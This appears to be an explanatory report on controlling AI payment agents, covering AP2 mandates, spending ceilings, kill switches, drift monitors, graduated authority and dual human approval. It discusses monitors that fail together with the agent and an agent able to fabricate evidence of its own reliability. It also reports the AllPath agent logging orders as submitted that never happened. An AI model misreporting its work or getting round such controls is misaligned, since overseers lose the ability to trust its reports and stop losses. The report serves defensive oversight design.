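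AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold trainers. Combined with the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The shopper asks for the trainers. The agent drafts open mandates that allow one pair, from one named merchant, for at most $200.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows the draft to the shopper. It confirms the shopper's identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates. They expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The shopper then leaves.
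3. The agent fills a basket on the merchant's site, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key. A hash ties them to the merchant's checkout.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates and compares them. The price is within the $200 maximum, the merchant is on the list and the hour is not up, so the provider issues a payment token for this purchase.
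6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates in the same way and starts the payment. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The processor and the merchant send back signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the agent returns with a $210 basket, the credential provider refuses it. When a condition cannot be settled, the merchant or the credential provider can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the shopper back to approve the exact purchase. So the protocol uses escalation only for purchases that do not fit the mandate.

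The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires every verification to run in deterministic code. For repeat purchases, a mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget, and the verifier must keep count.

The protection is weaker when one company plays several or all of the roles, since the business that runs the agent may then also check it. It is also weaker in the sample mandates, where the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the merchant relies on that company's word that the shopper agreed. Units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum price in cents, so the sample writes $200 as 20000, but another example in the same documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the shopper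 intended.

AP2 would also need an addition to stop the Friday fraud. It identifies a payee by a name, an identifier and sometimes a website, but not by a bank account number, so a fraudulent instruction that named the real supplier would match the list. The protocol's first version was for cards, where this matters less, and bank transfers are on its roadmap. Developers can add new conditions if they specify exactly how software should test them, so a firm could require that the account number has not changed since the mandate was signed.

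### Bounded action authority

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) explain in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that escalating only the payments an agent is unsure about is not enough, because the agent can be confident and wrong. For example, it may read an ambiguous message from a customer as permission to act. They propose "bounded action authority", a ceiling that applies regardless of the agent's confidence.

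Each action a has a value v(a), such as the amount of a refund. Each agent s has a ceiling κ(s), which also depends on the agent's context. The agent may act alone only if v(a) ≤ κ(s). Anything larger goes to a person, who can still approve it. A second ceiling, K(s), applies to the sum of v(a) over a rolling window. If the agent exceeds this ceiling, the software halts the agent until people have reviewed it.

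Aldridge and Krawciw designed the control for agents that deal with customers, but it suits the invoice agent too. On Friday the invoice, order and delivery note all agree, and the forged email looks like any other notice of new bank details, so the agent might reasonably report 98% confidence. A rule that escalates payments when confidence is below 95% would release the €480,000, but the ceiling holds it because it is over €100,000.

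Even an accurate confidence score doesn't account for the size of the loss. If the agent is 90% sure about a €500 invoice and 98% sure about the €480,000 Friday invoice, the expected losses are €50 and €9,600. Under the confidence rule, the agent would send the €500 invoice to a person and pay the Friday invoice without review.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its rule is that an agent escalates to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a spending limit. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so a strict reading sends every purchase to a person and makes the spending limit redundant. For the limit to have any effect, a firm has to accept small irreversible losses.

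The ceiling on the total deals with errors that are small but frequent. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy and starts sending €90 to customers who are owed nothing. A ceiling of €100 per refund would never trigger, but a ceiling of €20,000 a day would stop the agent after 222 refunds, even if each one looked reasonable.

Aldridge and Krawciw add that the team that builds the agent should not be the only one to decide how much it may spend. The ceiling should be lower if the agent acts without a person in the loop or if its actions are hard to reverse. If several agents run on the same vendor's model, the firm should also cap their combined total, because one update from the vendor could cause them all to make the same mistake.

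They did not test the ceilings, and their supporting cases are analogies. One is Situational Awareness, a $45 billion fund run on human judgement, where limits on individual positions did not prevent a firm-wide forced sell-off. Another is a tribunal ruling against Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot. That dispute was over a few hundred dollars, which most ceilings would have let through.

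### Switching an agent off

A kill switch lets people stop an agent without first working out what has gone wrong. At the invoice firm, it would suspend the gateway's credentials, freeze payments waiting for release, and send the bank a request to cancel any payments the bank has received but not yet sent. The switch has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Restarting the agent needs more care than stopping it, so the firm might let any manager pull the switch but require two to reset it.

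Software can also stop an agent automatically, for example when the agent exceeds its limit on total spending. Aldridge and Krawciw would add a trigger for fraud-screening agents, based on signals inside the model rather than the score it outputs. Fraudsters can learn to beat the score by varying their payments and watching which ones succeed. An internal signal, such as how far a payment lies from the data on which the firm validated the model, is harder to probe. When that signal crosses a threshold, they would hold the payment for a person to review, because declining it automatically would hurt genuine customers and approving it automatically would make the check pointless.

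A firm's own off switch does not help if the agent belongs to someone else or has copies running elsewhere. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but was giving his own views on its staff blog, proposes using the financial system as the switch. An agent that runs across several cloud services may have no single point where it can be shut down. But to do much in the economy, it has to pay people, and most payments pass through a small number of banks and card networks. They can see and block transactions, as they already do to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules.

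Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping their value or volume, restricting what they may be used for, and flagging unusual activity for escalation. In high-risk situations, authorities could cut agents off altogether. These rules would not apply to people's own accounts, and governments could relax them if the fears proved exaggerated. Agents might turn to cryptocurrency, but for now they would usually have to convert it into ordinary money, and authorities could watch those exchanges.

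The proposal depends on knowing which payments come from agents. If an agent logs in as its user and pays from the user's ordinary account, a register of agents' wallets will miss the payment. A switch at this level can also do damage if someone triggers it by mistake, which is one reason to prefer the graduated responses that Davidovic and Tourpe recommend.

### Software that watches for changes

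Limits compare a payment, or a total, with a chosen number, so they cannot detect when an agent starts to behave differently but stays within them. To show this, Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a trading program that began, partway through, to react six times as strongly to trading costs. A hard limit on its positions stayed in force throughout. The program broke no rule, and its profits need not have suffered.

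The monitor measures how strongly the program's decisions respond to costs and compares the result with the level at which the firm approved the program. The better version re-runs the program on altered costs while keeping every other input the same, and it raised the alarm 7 periods after the change. A simpler version, which only watched costs and decisions from outside, took 55 periods. Firms therefore have a reason to demand test access from their vendors, though they do not need to see inside the vendors' models.

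In a second simulation, closer to payments, a fraud-screening model began to treat membership of one customer group as a sign of fraud after it was retrained. The rate of wrongly declined payments rose from 11% to 25% in that group and fell to 5% among everyone else. The overall decline rate stayed at about 12.5% and fraud losses barely changed, so alarms on those two figures never went off. Aldridge and Krawciw instead tracked whether the model's errors were near misses or confident mistakes, and this measure triggered an alarm after 13 batches of 1,000 payments.

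Both results come from invented data with a fault that the researchers chose. With a weaker fault, the fraud monitor found only 83% of cases. It also requires a record of which payments were fraudulent, and in practice a firm learns this weeks later, when customers dispute them. The monitor would help the firm correct its screening model, but it would not have stopped the Friday payment.

### Payments that pass every check

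If the fraudster sends an invoice for €40,000 instead of €480,000, and a clerk has already added the new account to the approved list because of the forged email, the gateway releases the money. The amount is under the cap, the payee is on the list and the mandate is valid. The $31 spent on eggs would also have passed most caps.

Defenders of fixed limits can answer that a limit is meant to keep the worst loss affordable, not to ensure that each payment is correct. If the agent can send at most €200,000 a day in total, and the firm reviews its payments daily, a thief gets perhaps two days' worth, or €400,000, before someone notices. Human approvers also miss fraudulent payments, and their approval doesn't cap the loss. This is a good answer where the harm is financial and the firm can absorb it, though it doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

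Fixed limits are a poor answer to harms that don't depend on the amount spent. A spending cap would not have caught the fraud-screening model that turned away legitimate customers from one group. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* is named for a broader version of the problem, in which each agent obeys its own controls but the combined outcome is discriminatory. A firm can find that pattern only by examining the agents' decisions together.

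Mandates can also be too vague for software to enforce. AP2's documentation describes a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price and the number of tickets, but it cannot check "close to the main stage" until somebody turns the phrase into a list of seats. Because the agent drafts the mandate, any misunderstanding of the request goes into the document that the user signs. The protocol requires the agent to restate the intended purchase to the user, which helps only if the user reads carefully.

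The firm can let the agent make only payments that meet conditions code can test, and send the rest to a person. An instruction such as "Pay valid supplier invoices" leaves the agent to decide what is valid. The firm could instead require a matching order number, an amount within 2% of the order, and an account that has not changed for 60 days. Strict conditions will stop some genuine payments, for instance when a supplier adds a delivery charge, so the firm has to choose between more interruptions and a looser mandate.

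A monitoring model may also make the same errors as the agent, especially if both run on the same vendor's model. Even different models may make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar data. The monitor, like a second human approver, needs independent evidence, such as the bank's check on the account holder's name or the supplier's payment history. Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend that firms log which version of a vendor's model produced each decision, so that they can trace a sudden change to an update.

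If the agent and its monitor fail together, the loss depends on the caps. A forged email cannot change the result of checking a payment against a fixed cap, provided that nobody raises the cap because the agent appears reliable. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized? (2026)* therefore treats the fixed cap as a security boundary that must hold against an attacker. The agent can gain or lose authority below the cap based on its behaviour, but evidence of that behaviour cannot protect against an agent that can fabricate it.

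## The case for widening a system's authority as its record grows

A fixed cap can keep the worst loss affordable, but when a firm installs an agent, it doesn't know how often the agent will be wrong. Giving an unreliable agent too much authority will lose the firm money, while giving a reliable one too little will keep people approving payments that the agent would have got right. Supporters of earned authority therefore want people to approve every payment at first and record each correction, so that the firm can raise the agent's authority limit once its record is good enough.

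These approvals stop wrong payments and also show how well the agent handles the firm's own invoices, which a vendor's benchmark cannot do. The extra work is also temporary. Approving 3,000 invoices at two minutes each takes 100 hours in total, whereas approving all 10,000 takes 333 hours every month. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, compares the agent to a new employee, who starts with little authority and earns more by doing the job well. The employee loses trust if the work gets worse or if months pass without any evidence of the work.

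### Stages of authority

Suppose the invoice firm starts its agent with no authority. The figures in this table are invented, but the firm would have to set its own before the agent's first payment.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it must achieve to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Drafts payments, which clerks compare with their own and pay themselves | 1,000 drafts with at most 5 errors |
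| Paying after approval | Sends each payment once a person has approved it | 3,000 comparable payments with no errors in the drafts, and overrides below 1% |
| Paying alone below a limit | Pays invoices under €1,000 without asking | 3,000 approved payments of €1,000 to €5,000 with no errors, and none in a random sample of those it paid alone |
| Paying alone below a higher limit | Pays invoices under €5,000 without asking | The same test for each further rise, up to the gateway's fixed cap of €100,000 |

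An error here means a draft with the wrong payee, account, amount or date, or a second payment of the same invoice. An override is any draft that a person changes or rejects, even for a reason the agent could not have known, such as a dispute over the goods. If the firm doesn't define these terms until it has results, someone who wants the agent given more authority can relabel an error as an override.

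The limit rises to €5,000 based on payments between €1,000 and €5,000, which people were still approving. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies the same principle to skills, with an agent earning authority separately for each one. It gains more authority for a skill only if people corrected fewer of its latest outputs than they did three batches earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed threshold, and a person has authorised the change. If the firm can score quality reliably, enough of the outputs must also pass.

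The requirement to improve would hold back even a perfect agent, because an agent with no corrections in the first batch cannot have fewer in the second. A firm that copies the rule should require only that the correction rate has not risen. Weber and Taneja's small pilot scored the quality of written answers and did not test the promotion rule.

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* bases an agent's authority on a score out of 100 for its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, and safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency make up the rest. Every agent starts with read-only permission. It needs at least 96 points to enter the top tier, where it has full access and people audit its actions afterwards. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with perfect marks elsewhere could enter that tier while getting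 16% of its tasks wrong. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety so that high marks elsewhere cannot make up for a low safety score. A payment system would also need a minimum for accuracy.

Authority should fall faster than it rises. Weber and Taneja's system demotes an agent automatically when the correction rate passes a limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar, and AWS demotes one as soon as safety drops below its minimum. At the invoice firm, any of these events would send the affected payments back to human approval at once:

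- The agent pays the wrong account or pays an invoice twice.
- People override more than 2% of its latest 500 drafts.
- The vendor updates the model, or the firm changes the agent's prompt or tools.
- The agent fails a planted test, such as a fake invoice with a changed account number.
- Nobody has reviewed any of its payments for 90 days.

An agent that has lost authority should need fresh evidence to regain it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a policy that moves control between an AI system and a person. The policy became more likely to put the person in charge after incidents, and more likely to return control to the AI system during quiet periods under human control. It scored better on a combined measure of quality, risk and cost than leaving either permanently in charge. But a quiet month when people made the payments is poor evidence that the agent's fault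 has gone. Sato's proposal reduces an agent's authority during months without evidence, which is a safer default for payments.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of payments wrong, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that n payments in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

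(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 correct payments the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An agent with a higher error rate would make 3,000 correct payments in a row less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but this record is too short to establish that.

| Correct payments in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments a month at that rate, out of 10,000 |
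|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this formula to examine a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals, a record consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Even 50 perfect actions, the length of AWS's window, are consistent with a rate as high as 5.8%. The last column matters because a low rate per payment can still produce many errors over a month. The cost of ten wrong payments depends on their amounts, so the firm cannot set a limit in euros from the error rate alone.

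*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also describes restarting the count from zero after each rejection. This is more lenient than it looks, because it gives a poor agent repeated chances to pass. An agent that gets 0.15% of payments wrong, 1.5 times the firm's bound, has only about a 1% chance of getting its next 3,000 right. But if the firm keeps restarting the count, the agent will eventually pass, after an average of about 60,000 payments, which this firm makes in six months.

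The firm can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many payments to examine and how many errors to accept. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of trained control software, calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 payments with no errors, 4,750 with one, or 6,300 with two. The firm could therefore commit to judging the agent on 6,300 payments and allowing two errors.

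The firm also has to choose its thresholds without looking at the test results. *READY or Not* (2026) selected thresholds on one set of cases and froze them before evaluating the systems on 375 others. If the firm tries several limits on the same record and keeps the highest one that passes, it may pick a limit that passed by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) deals with this by testing all the candidate rules together, then choosing, from those that pass, the one that automates the most work. It estimates each rule's error rate among only the answers that the rule would release. The firm should likewise measure errors among the payments an agent would make alone, since the agent's overall record may be better than its record on those payments.

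### Payments the record does not cover

The 3/n bound applies to future payments only if they resemble past ones. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 correct payments were under €1,000 and the other 30 were above €100,000. For the large payments alone, the record supports a bound of only 9.5%. A firm that makes 100 large payments a month would need two and a half years to reach 3,000, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Because evidence builds up fastest where errors cost least, this approach suits small invoices much better than the €480,000 one.

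New kinds of payee cause a similar problem. An agent that has paid 3,000 domestic suppliers correctly may never have read a foreign tax invoice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that includes testing methods for robots, warns that these bounds do not show that a system will cope when conditions change, and that trials may be correlated if they share a setup. If 3,000 invoices come from ten suppliers, each with its own template, and the agent's errors come from misreading templates, the firm has run closer to ten tests than 3,000.

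The calculation does not hold for deliberate fraud, because a fraudster chooses which payment to attack. If nobody tried to deceive the agent during its 3,000 payments, the record contains no evidence of how it responds to deception. A fraudster could send small, genuine invoices until the agent's limit rises, and then send a false one.

The fraudster can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies whether agents could complete dangerous tasks, points out that a record of failed attempts is evidence about single attempts, while the risk comes from repeated ones. Even if each forged invoice had a 0.1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes observing no failures from guaranteeing a failure rate. It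 argues that a count can be interpreted only alongside how the cases were sampled, what behaviour was tested and what was defined as an error.

When the vendor updates the model, the firm's record comes from an agent it no longer uses. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) therefore calls for retesting the boundaries between levels of authority and the conditions for escalation, as well as accuracy. A new model might match invoices better than the old one but fail to stop when an account number changes. AWS runs every changed agent against known cases, including attempts to trick it, and blocks its release if it takes a single unauthorised action in those attempts. The firm could similarly replay old invoices to avoid starting from nothing, but this would test the new model only on problems the firm already knew about.

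Some errors surface after the firm has counted a payment as correct. A supplier who receives €900 twice may not mention it, and one whose money went to a thief may not complain until several reminders have gone unanswered. The firm should wait, perhaps for 90 days, before it adds a payment to the record.

### Who may change the limit

Raising the limit can matter more than approving any one invoice, because a higher limit lets many future payments through without human review. A manager who could change the limit without a second person's approval could also get around dual authorisation. For example, the manager might raise the limit to €100,000 at noon, let the agent pay a €90,000 invoice from an accomplice, and restore the old limit by one o'clock.

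Two people should therefore approve every increase. At the example firm these could be the finance director and a risk manager who neither built the agent nor gets credit for the hours it saves. One person, or the software alone, should be able to lower the limit, because an unnecessary reduction usually causes only some delay and extra approvals.

The two approvers also have to control changes that have much the same effect as raising the limit, such as moving a supplier into the routine class, shortening the 90-day wait or redefining an error. They should see figures from logs that the agent cannot edit, and the new limit should go into a mandate that lapses on a set date unless they renew it. Weber and Taneja ask for only one person's authorisation. In AWS's pattern, an agent moves up by sustaining its score, which gives a lot of power to whoever sets the weights and thresholds.

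### An agent that cannot restore its own authority

Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, describe a working agent whose authority can fall automatically but rises only when a person decides. AllPath trades shares at live market prices in a simulated account and tracks a copy of its operator's real holdings without placing orders for them. Every night it reviews the day and proposes changes to its own trading rules. Software prevents those proposals from changing the agent's level of authorisation, and only the operator can change its caps. This protection fixed a vulnerability that a reviewer had found while testing attacks on the system.

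For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang, who is also the operator, had to approve each of the software's nightly proposals. For the next five weeks, the software applied proposals as soon as they passed its checks. If the account had fallen by more than a set fraction from its peak, proposals would have needed confirmation again until a person reset the system. The account never fell that far, so this safeguard is untested in practice. Changes that came through AllPath's chat channel needed approval throughout.

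| Proposals in 2026 | Who decided | Approved or applied | Rejected | Replaced by a newer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly changes, 11–27 August | Zhang | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly changes, 27 August–2 October | Software | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes from chat, 28 August–2 October | Zhang | 53 | 1 | 3 |
| Share orders sent for approval, August–September | Zhang | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Both vetoed nightly proposals passed every software check. They would have bought shares near the market price after a rise, and Zhang rejected them, believing that the chip industry's rally was part of a cycle. The 56 automatic changes faced only checks of form, such as whether the proposal was up to date, so the lack of rejections does not mean that all 56 were wise.

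Two vetoes in six decisions is a rejection rate of one-third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%. Zhang and Li gave the agent wider authority as a planned comparison of the two arrangements, partly because approval had taken a median of 8.8 hours, and not because its record had earned it. A firm with a 1% limit on overrides would have kept the agent under approval. Zhang removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent later added by itself, after a median of eight days, though Zhang and Li caution that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. An operator can still withdraw a trading rule after eight days, but by then could not recover a payment to a thief.

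The evidence comes from one operator over seven and a half weeks. No real money was at risk, and the market changed between the two periods. Zhang and Li do not claim that either arrangement was safer.

One of AllPath's faults would matter in any system that gives agents more authority based on their record. When the broker returned a success message without an order number, AllPath logged the order as submitted. It used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never happened, and Zhang found the problem only by reading the journal. An invoice agent with the same fault could earn authority from payments that never reached the supplier. The firm should count successful payments from its bank statements rather than the agent's own log.

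### How people widen authority without a rule

People also give agents more authority without written criteria for doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

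The comparison may partly reflect different kinds of users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The data also come from one company's product, used mostly for software work.

Programmers can often undo what an agent does. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined on its wider platform to be irreversible. A released payment is often irreversible, so the firm can copy the experienced users' habit of watching and interrupting only if it leaves time between the agent's decision and the release.

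Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about a type of command. Supporters of earned authority can cite this in favour of formal stages. Staff who have approved payments to the same supplier a hundred times will look for a way to skip the check. If the firm gives them a formal procedure for raising the limit, it at least knows when the limit has changed.

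### Learning the limit from past approvals

Software could instead work out the limit from a person's past decisions. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a gateway that estimates how likely the supervisor is to approve each action. It assumes that the supervisor has some underlying tolerance f(x) for an action x, and that

Pr(approve x) = Φ(f(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The software cannot observe f directly, so it estimates f from past approvals and denials. Similar actions share evidence, and older decisions count for less. If the estimated probability is above an upper threshold, the gateway allows the action. If it is below a lower threshold, the gateway blocks it, and in between it asks. It starts by asking about any tool it knows nothing about.

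Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor, because no public data set follows one person's approvals over time. The gateway asked the supervisor 508 times across the 940 decisions that counted towards the result. In the validation phase, it decided 68% of actions by itself, with 97.3% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 2.4%. That false-allow rate might be tolerable for edits to files that a programmer can restore, but it is far above the 0.1% that the invoice firm wants for payments.

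The simulation also showed that once the gateway is confident about a kind of action, it stops requesting approval and so does not detect whether the supervisor has since become stricter. The gateway learned the supervisor's boundary at least as well from requests made at random as from requests made only when it was unsure. The invoice firm could therefore send a random sample of payments for approval, even when the software is confident about them.

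*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts this kind of learning with an "always allow" button, which is permanent and covers only one action. Learned preferences extend to similar actions and can fade over time. Extending permission to similar cases can be dangerous with payments. The Friday invoice resembles every earlier payment to that supplier except for its account number, so a model trained on those approvals might rate it as safe.

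The method also predicts what the supervisor would approve, which may differ from what the firm should pay. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) draws a similar distinction for shopping agents. It starts from the view that a good match with the shopper's taste does not by itself justify a purchase, and that the price, the evidence about the product and the chance of reversing the purchase also matter. In its study, 15 people judged how far an agent should go in 270 cases.

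Ou counts it as an advantage that the share of automatic approvals rises without anyone adjusting a threshold. For payments, this would bypass the two people who are supposed to decide whether to raise the limit. The firm could still use the model to refer payments for approval more often than its rules require, or to suggest a higher limit for those two people to consider.

### When reviewers stop checking

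The main objection to earned authority is that a good record makes supervisors less attentive, and they then make fewer corrections, which improves the record further. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers of a coding tool each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

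Suppose reviewers at the invoice firm began to catch fewer errors in the same way, while the agent continued to get 1% of its drafts wrong. Recorded corrections would fall from 0.17% of drafts to 0.05%. The rate would be low and falling, as Weber and Taneja's rule requires, so the agent could gain authority because its reviewers were tired.

A very careful reviewer can mislead the firm too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that if a person catches every bad action, the clean record that follows is evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent. So the firm has to count errors in the agent's drafts, including those that people corrected before payment.

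Weber and Taneja recommend periodically testing reviewers with planted errors. The firm could add fake invoices with altered account numbers to the approval queue and set the gateway to refuse them even if a reviewer approves them. The firm could also use the results to correct the bound. If reviewers catch a fraction c of planted errors and find no real errors in n drafts, the bound becomes about 3/(c × n). With 3,000 drafts, the bound is 0.11% if reviewers catch 90% of planted errors. If they catch only 5%, it is 2%, or 200 possible errors a month. The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the firm should also have a second team recheck a random sample of drafts without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

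Raising the limit for routine payments might help reviewers concentrate on the rest, though they could also become careless about an agent that rarely fails. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. People may look harder at a few substantial decisions than at many small ones, or the plans may have given them more to disagree with.

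## Whether approvers catch wrong payments and what a second one adds

Dual authorisation and earned authority both depend on people noticing when a payment is wrong. If approvers miss most wrong payments, a second signature stops few of them, and a clean record is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. How much a second approver helps depends on how often each approver misses a wrong payment and how often both miss the same one.

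### How often both approvers miss

Suppose each approver misses a share m of wrong payments, and their misses have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one approver makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same payments. The share that gets past both is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

Two independent approvers would both miss m², and the second term adds the overlap. It comes from scoring each approver 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of that score is m(1 − m), and multiplying it by r gives the covariance of the two approvers' scores. If each misses 30% of wrong payments, so that m = 0.3, the results are:

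| Correlation r | Wrong payments that both miss | Share of one approver's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 44% |
| 0.43 | 18% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 23.7% | 79% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

A single approver lets through 30 of every 100 wrong payments. A second approver stops 21 of those 30 if the two miss payments independently, but only 12 if their misses have a correlation of 0.43. A correlation of that size is not extreme, as it is about 0.44 in the earlier example, where the clerk and the manager each miss one wrong payment in ten and the manager misses half of what the clerk lets through.

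Several things raise r. Approvers who read the same screen or summary share its gaps and mistakes. A junior approver may defer to a finance director who has already signed, and each may assume the other has checked the payment.

Adding approvers does little to catch faults that the screen doesn't show. If 155 of 1,000 wrong payments look normal on the screen that all approvers use, every approver misses those 155. Each also independently misses about 17% of the other 845, or 145 more, so one approver misses 300 in total. Two approvers miss the 155 plus about 25 others, or 180, which is the 18% in the table. A third approver using the same screen reduces the total to about 159, and adding more can't reduce it below 155.

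### When people share a check

The formula treats m as fixed, but people may try less hard when they know somebody else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested it in two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated process. Some worked alone and others with a partner.

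People working in pairs who expected only the team's result to be assessed made fewer cross-checks and individually found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Their combined result was no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did.

If the same thing happened to an approver who would catch 70% of wrong payments alone, she would catch 52.5% as one of a pair. Two such approvers would together catch 77% if their misses were independent, instead of the 91% the firm might have expected. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, they would catch 70%, the same as one approver working alone, while using twice the staff time.

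The partners in Cymek's study watched the process at the same time, like two managers who receive the same alert. Payment approvers more often check one after the other. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) studied that arrangement by asking people to find a letter E hidden in simulated mammograms. In one experiment, participants did not see their partner's marks, and knowing that someone else also checked the images did not make them search less.

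In the other experiment, which analysed 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were placed by a script. The marks were correct for 240 images, but the script left nine targets unmarked in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Pairs still found an average of 6.1 of the nine unmarked targets, while people working alone found 3.2.

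This is good evidence for a second approver, although pairs also raised more false alarms (4.3 per pair, compared with 1.6 for people working alone), which for a firm would mean holding more genuine payments. But every target in the experiment was visible to anyone who looked hard enough, whereas a fraudster's account number looks like any other. Unlike a treasury manager, participants also had nothing else to do. In an earlier version of the experiment with several tasks at once, second inspectors cut their effort considerably, and Cymek suspects the heavier workload was why.

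Cymek describes a study in which people proofread a document that somebody else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier checker was highly reliable, but not if the earlier checker was mediocre. A firm that sends payments to its most respected approver first may therefore get a less careful check from the next one.

### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used double-checks for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital, then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

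Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study found no clear benefit. The 36 independent checks were too few to establish whether independent checking works.

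Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when policy did not require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for. But the doses nurses chose to double-check may also have differed in other ways.

Mandatory payment approvals are much like the mandatory checks on those wards, because the second person usually sees what the first has prepared. They also take a comparable amount of time. The ward double-checks averaged 6.4 minutes each, and at that rate the invoice firm's 100 escalated payments would take about 11 hours a month. The nurses had one advantage, because they could compare the drug with a prescription from inside the hospital, while the invoice and the notice of new bank details that the firm's approvers compare both come from outside.

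Other hospital studies are more favourable to double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, linked it to lower odds that an error was harmful. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked it to a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to prefer double-checking to single-checking.

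Part of the disagreement may come from what hospitals record as a double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, cautions that a documented check need not have been independent or attentive. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Two names in a payment log likewise don't show that the checks were independent or attentive.

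### Checking a machine's work

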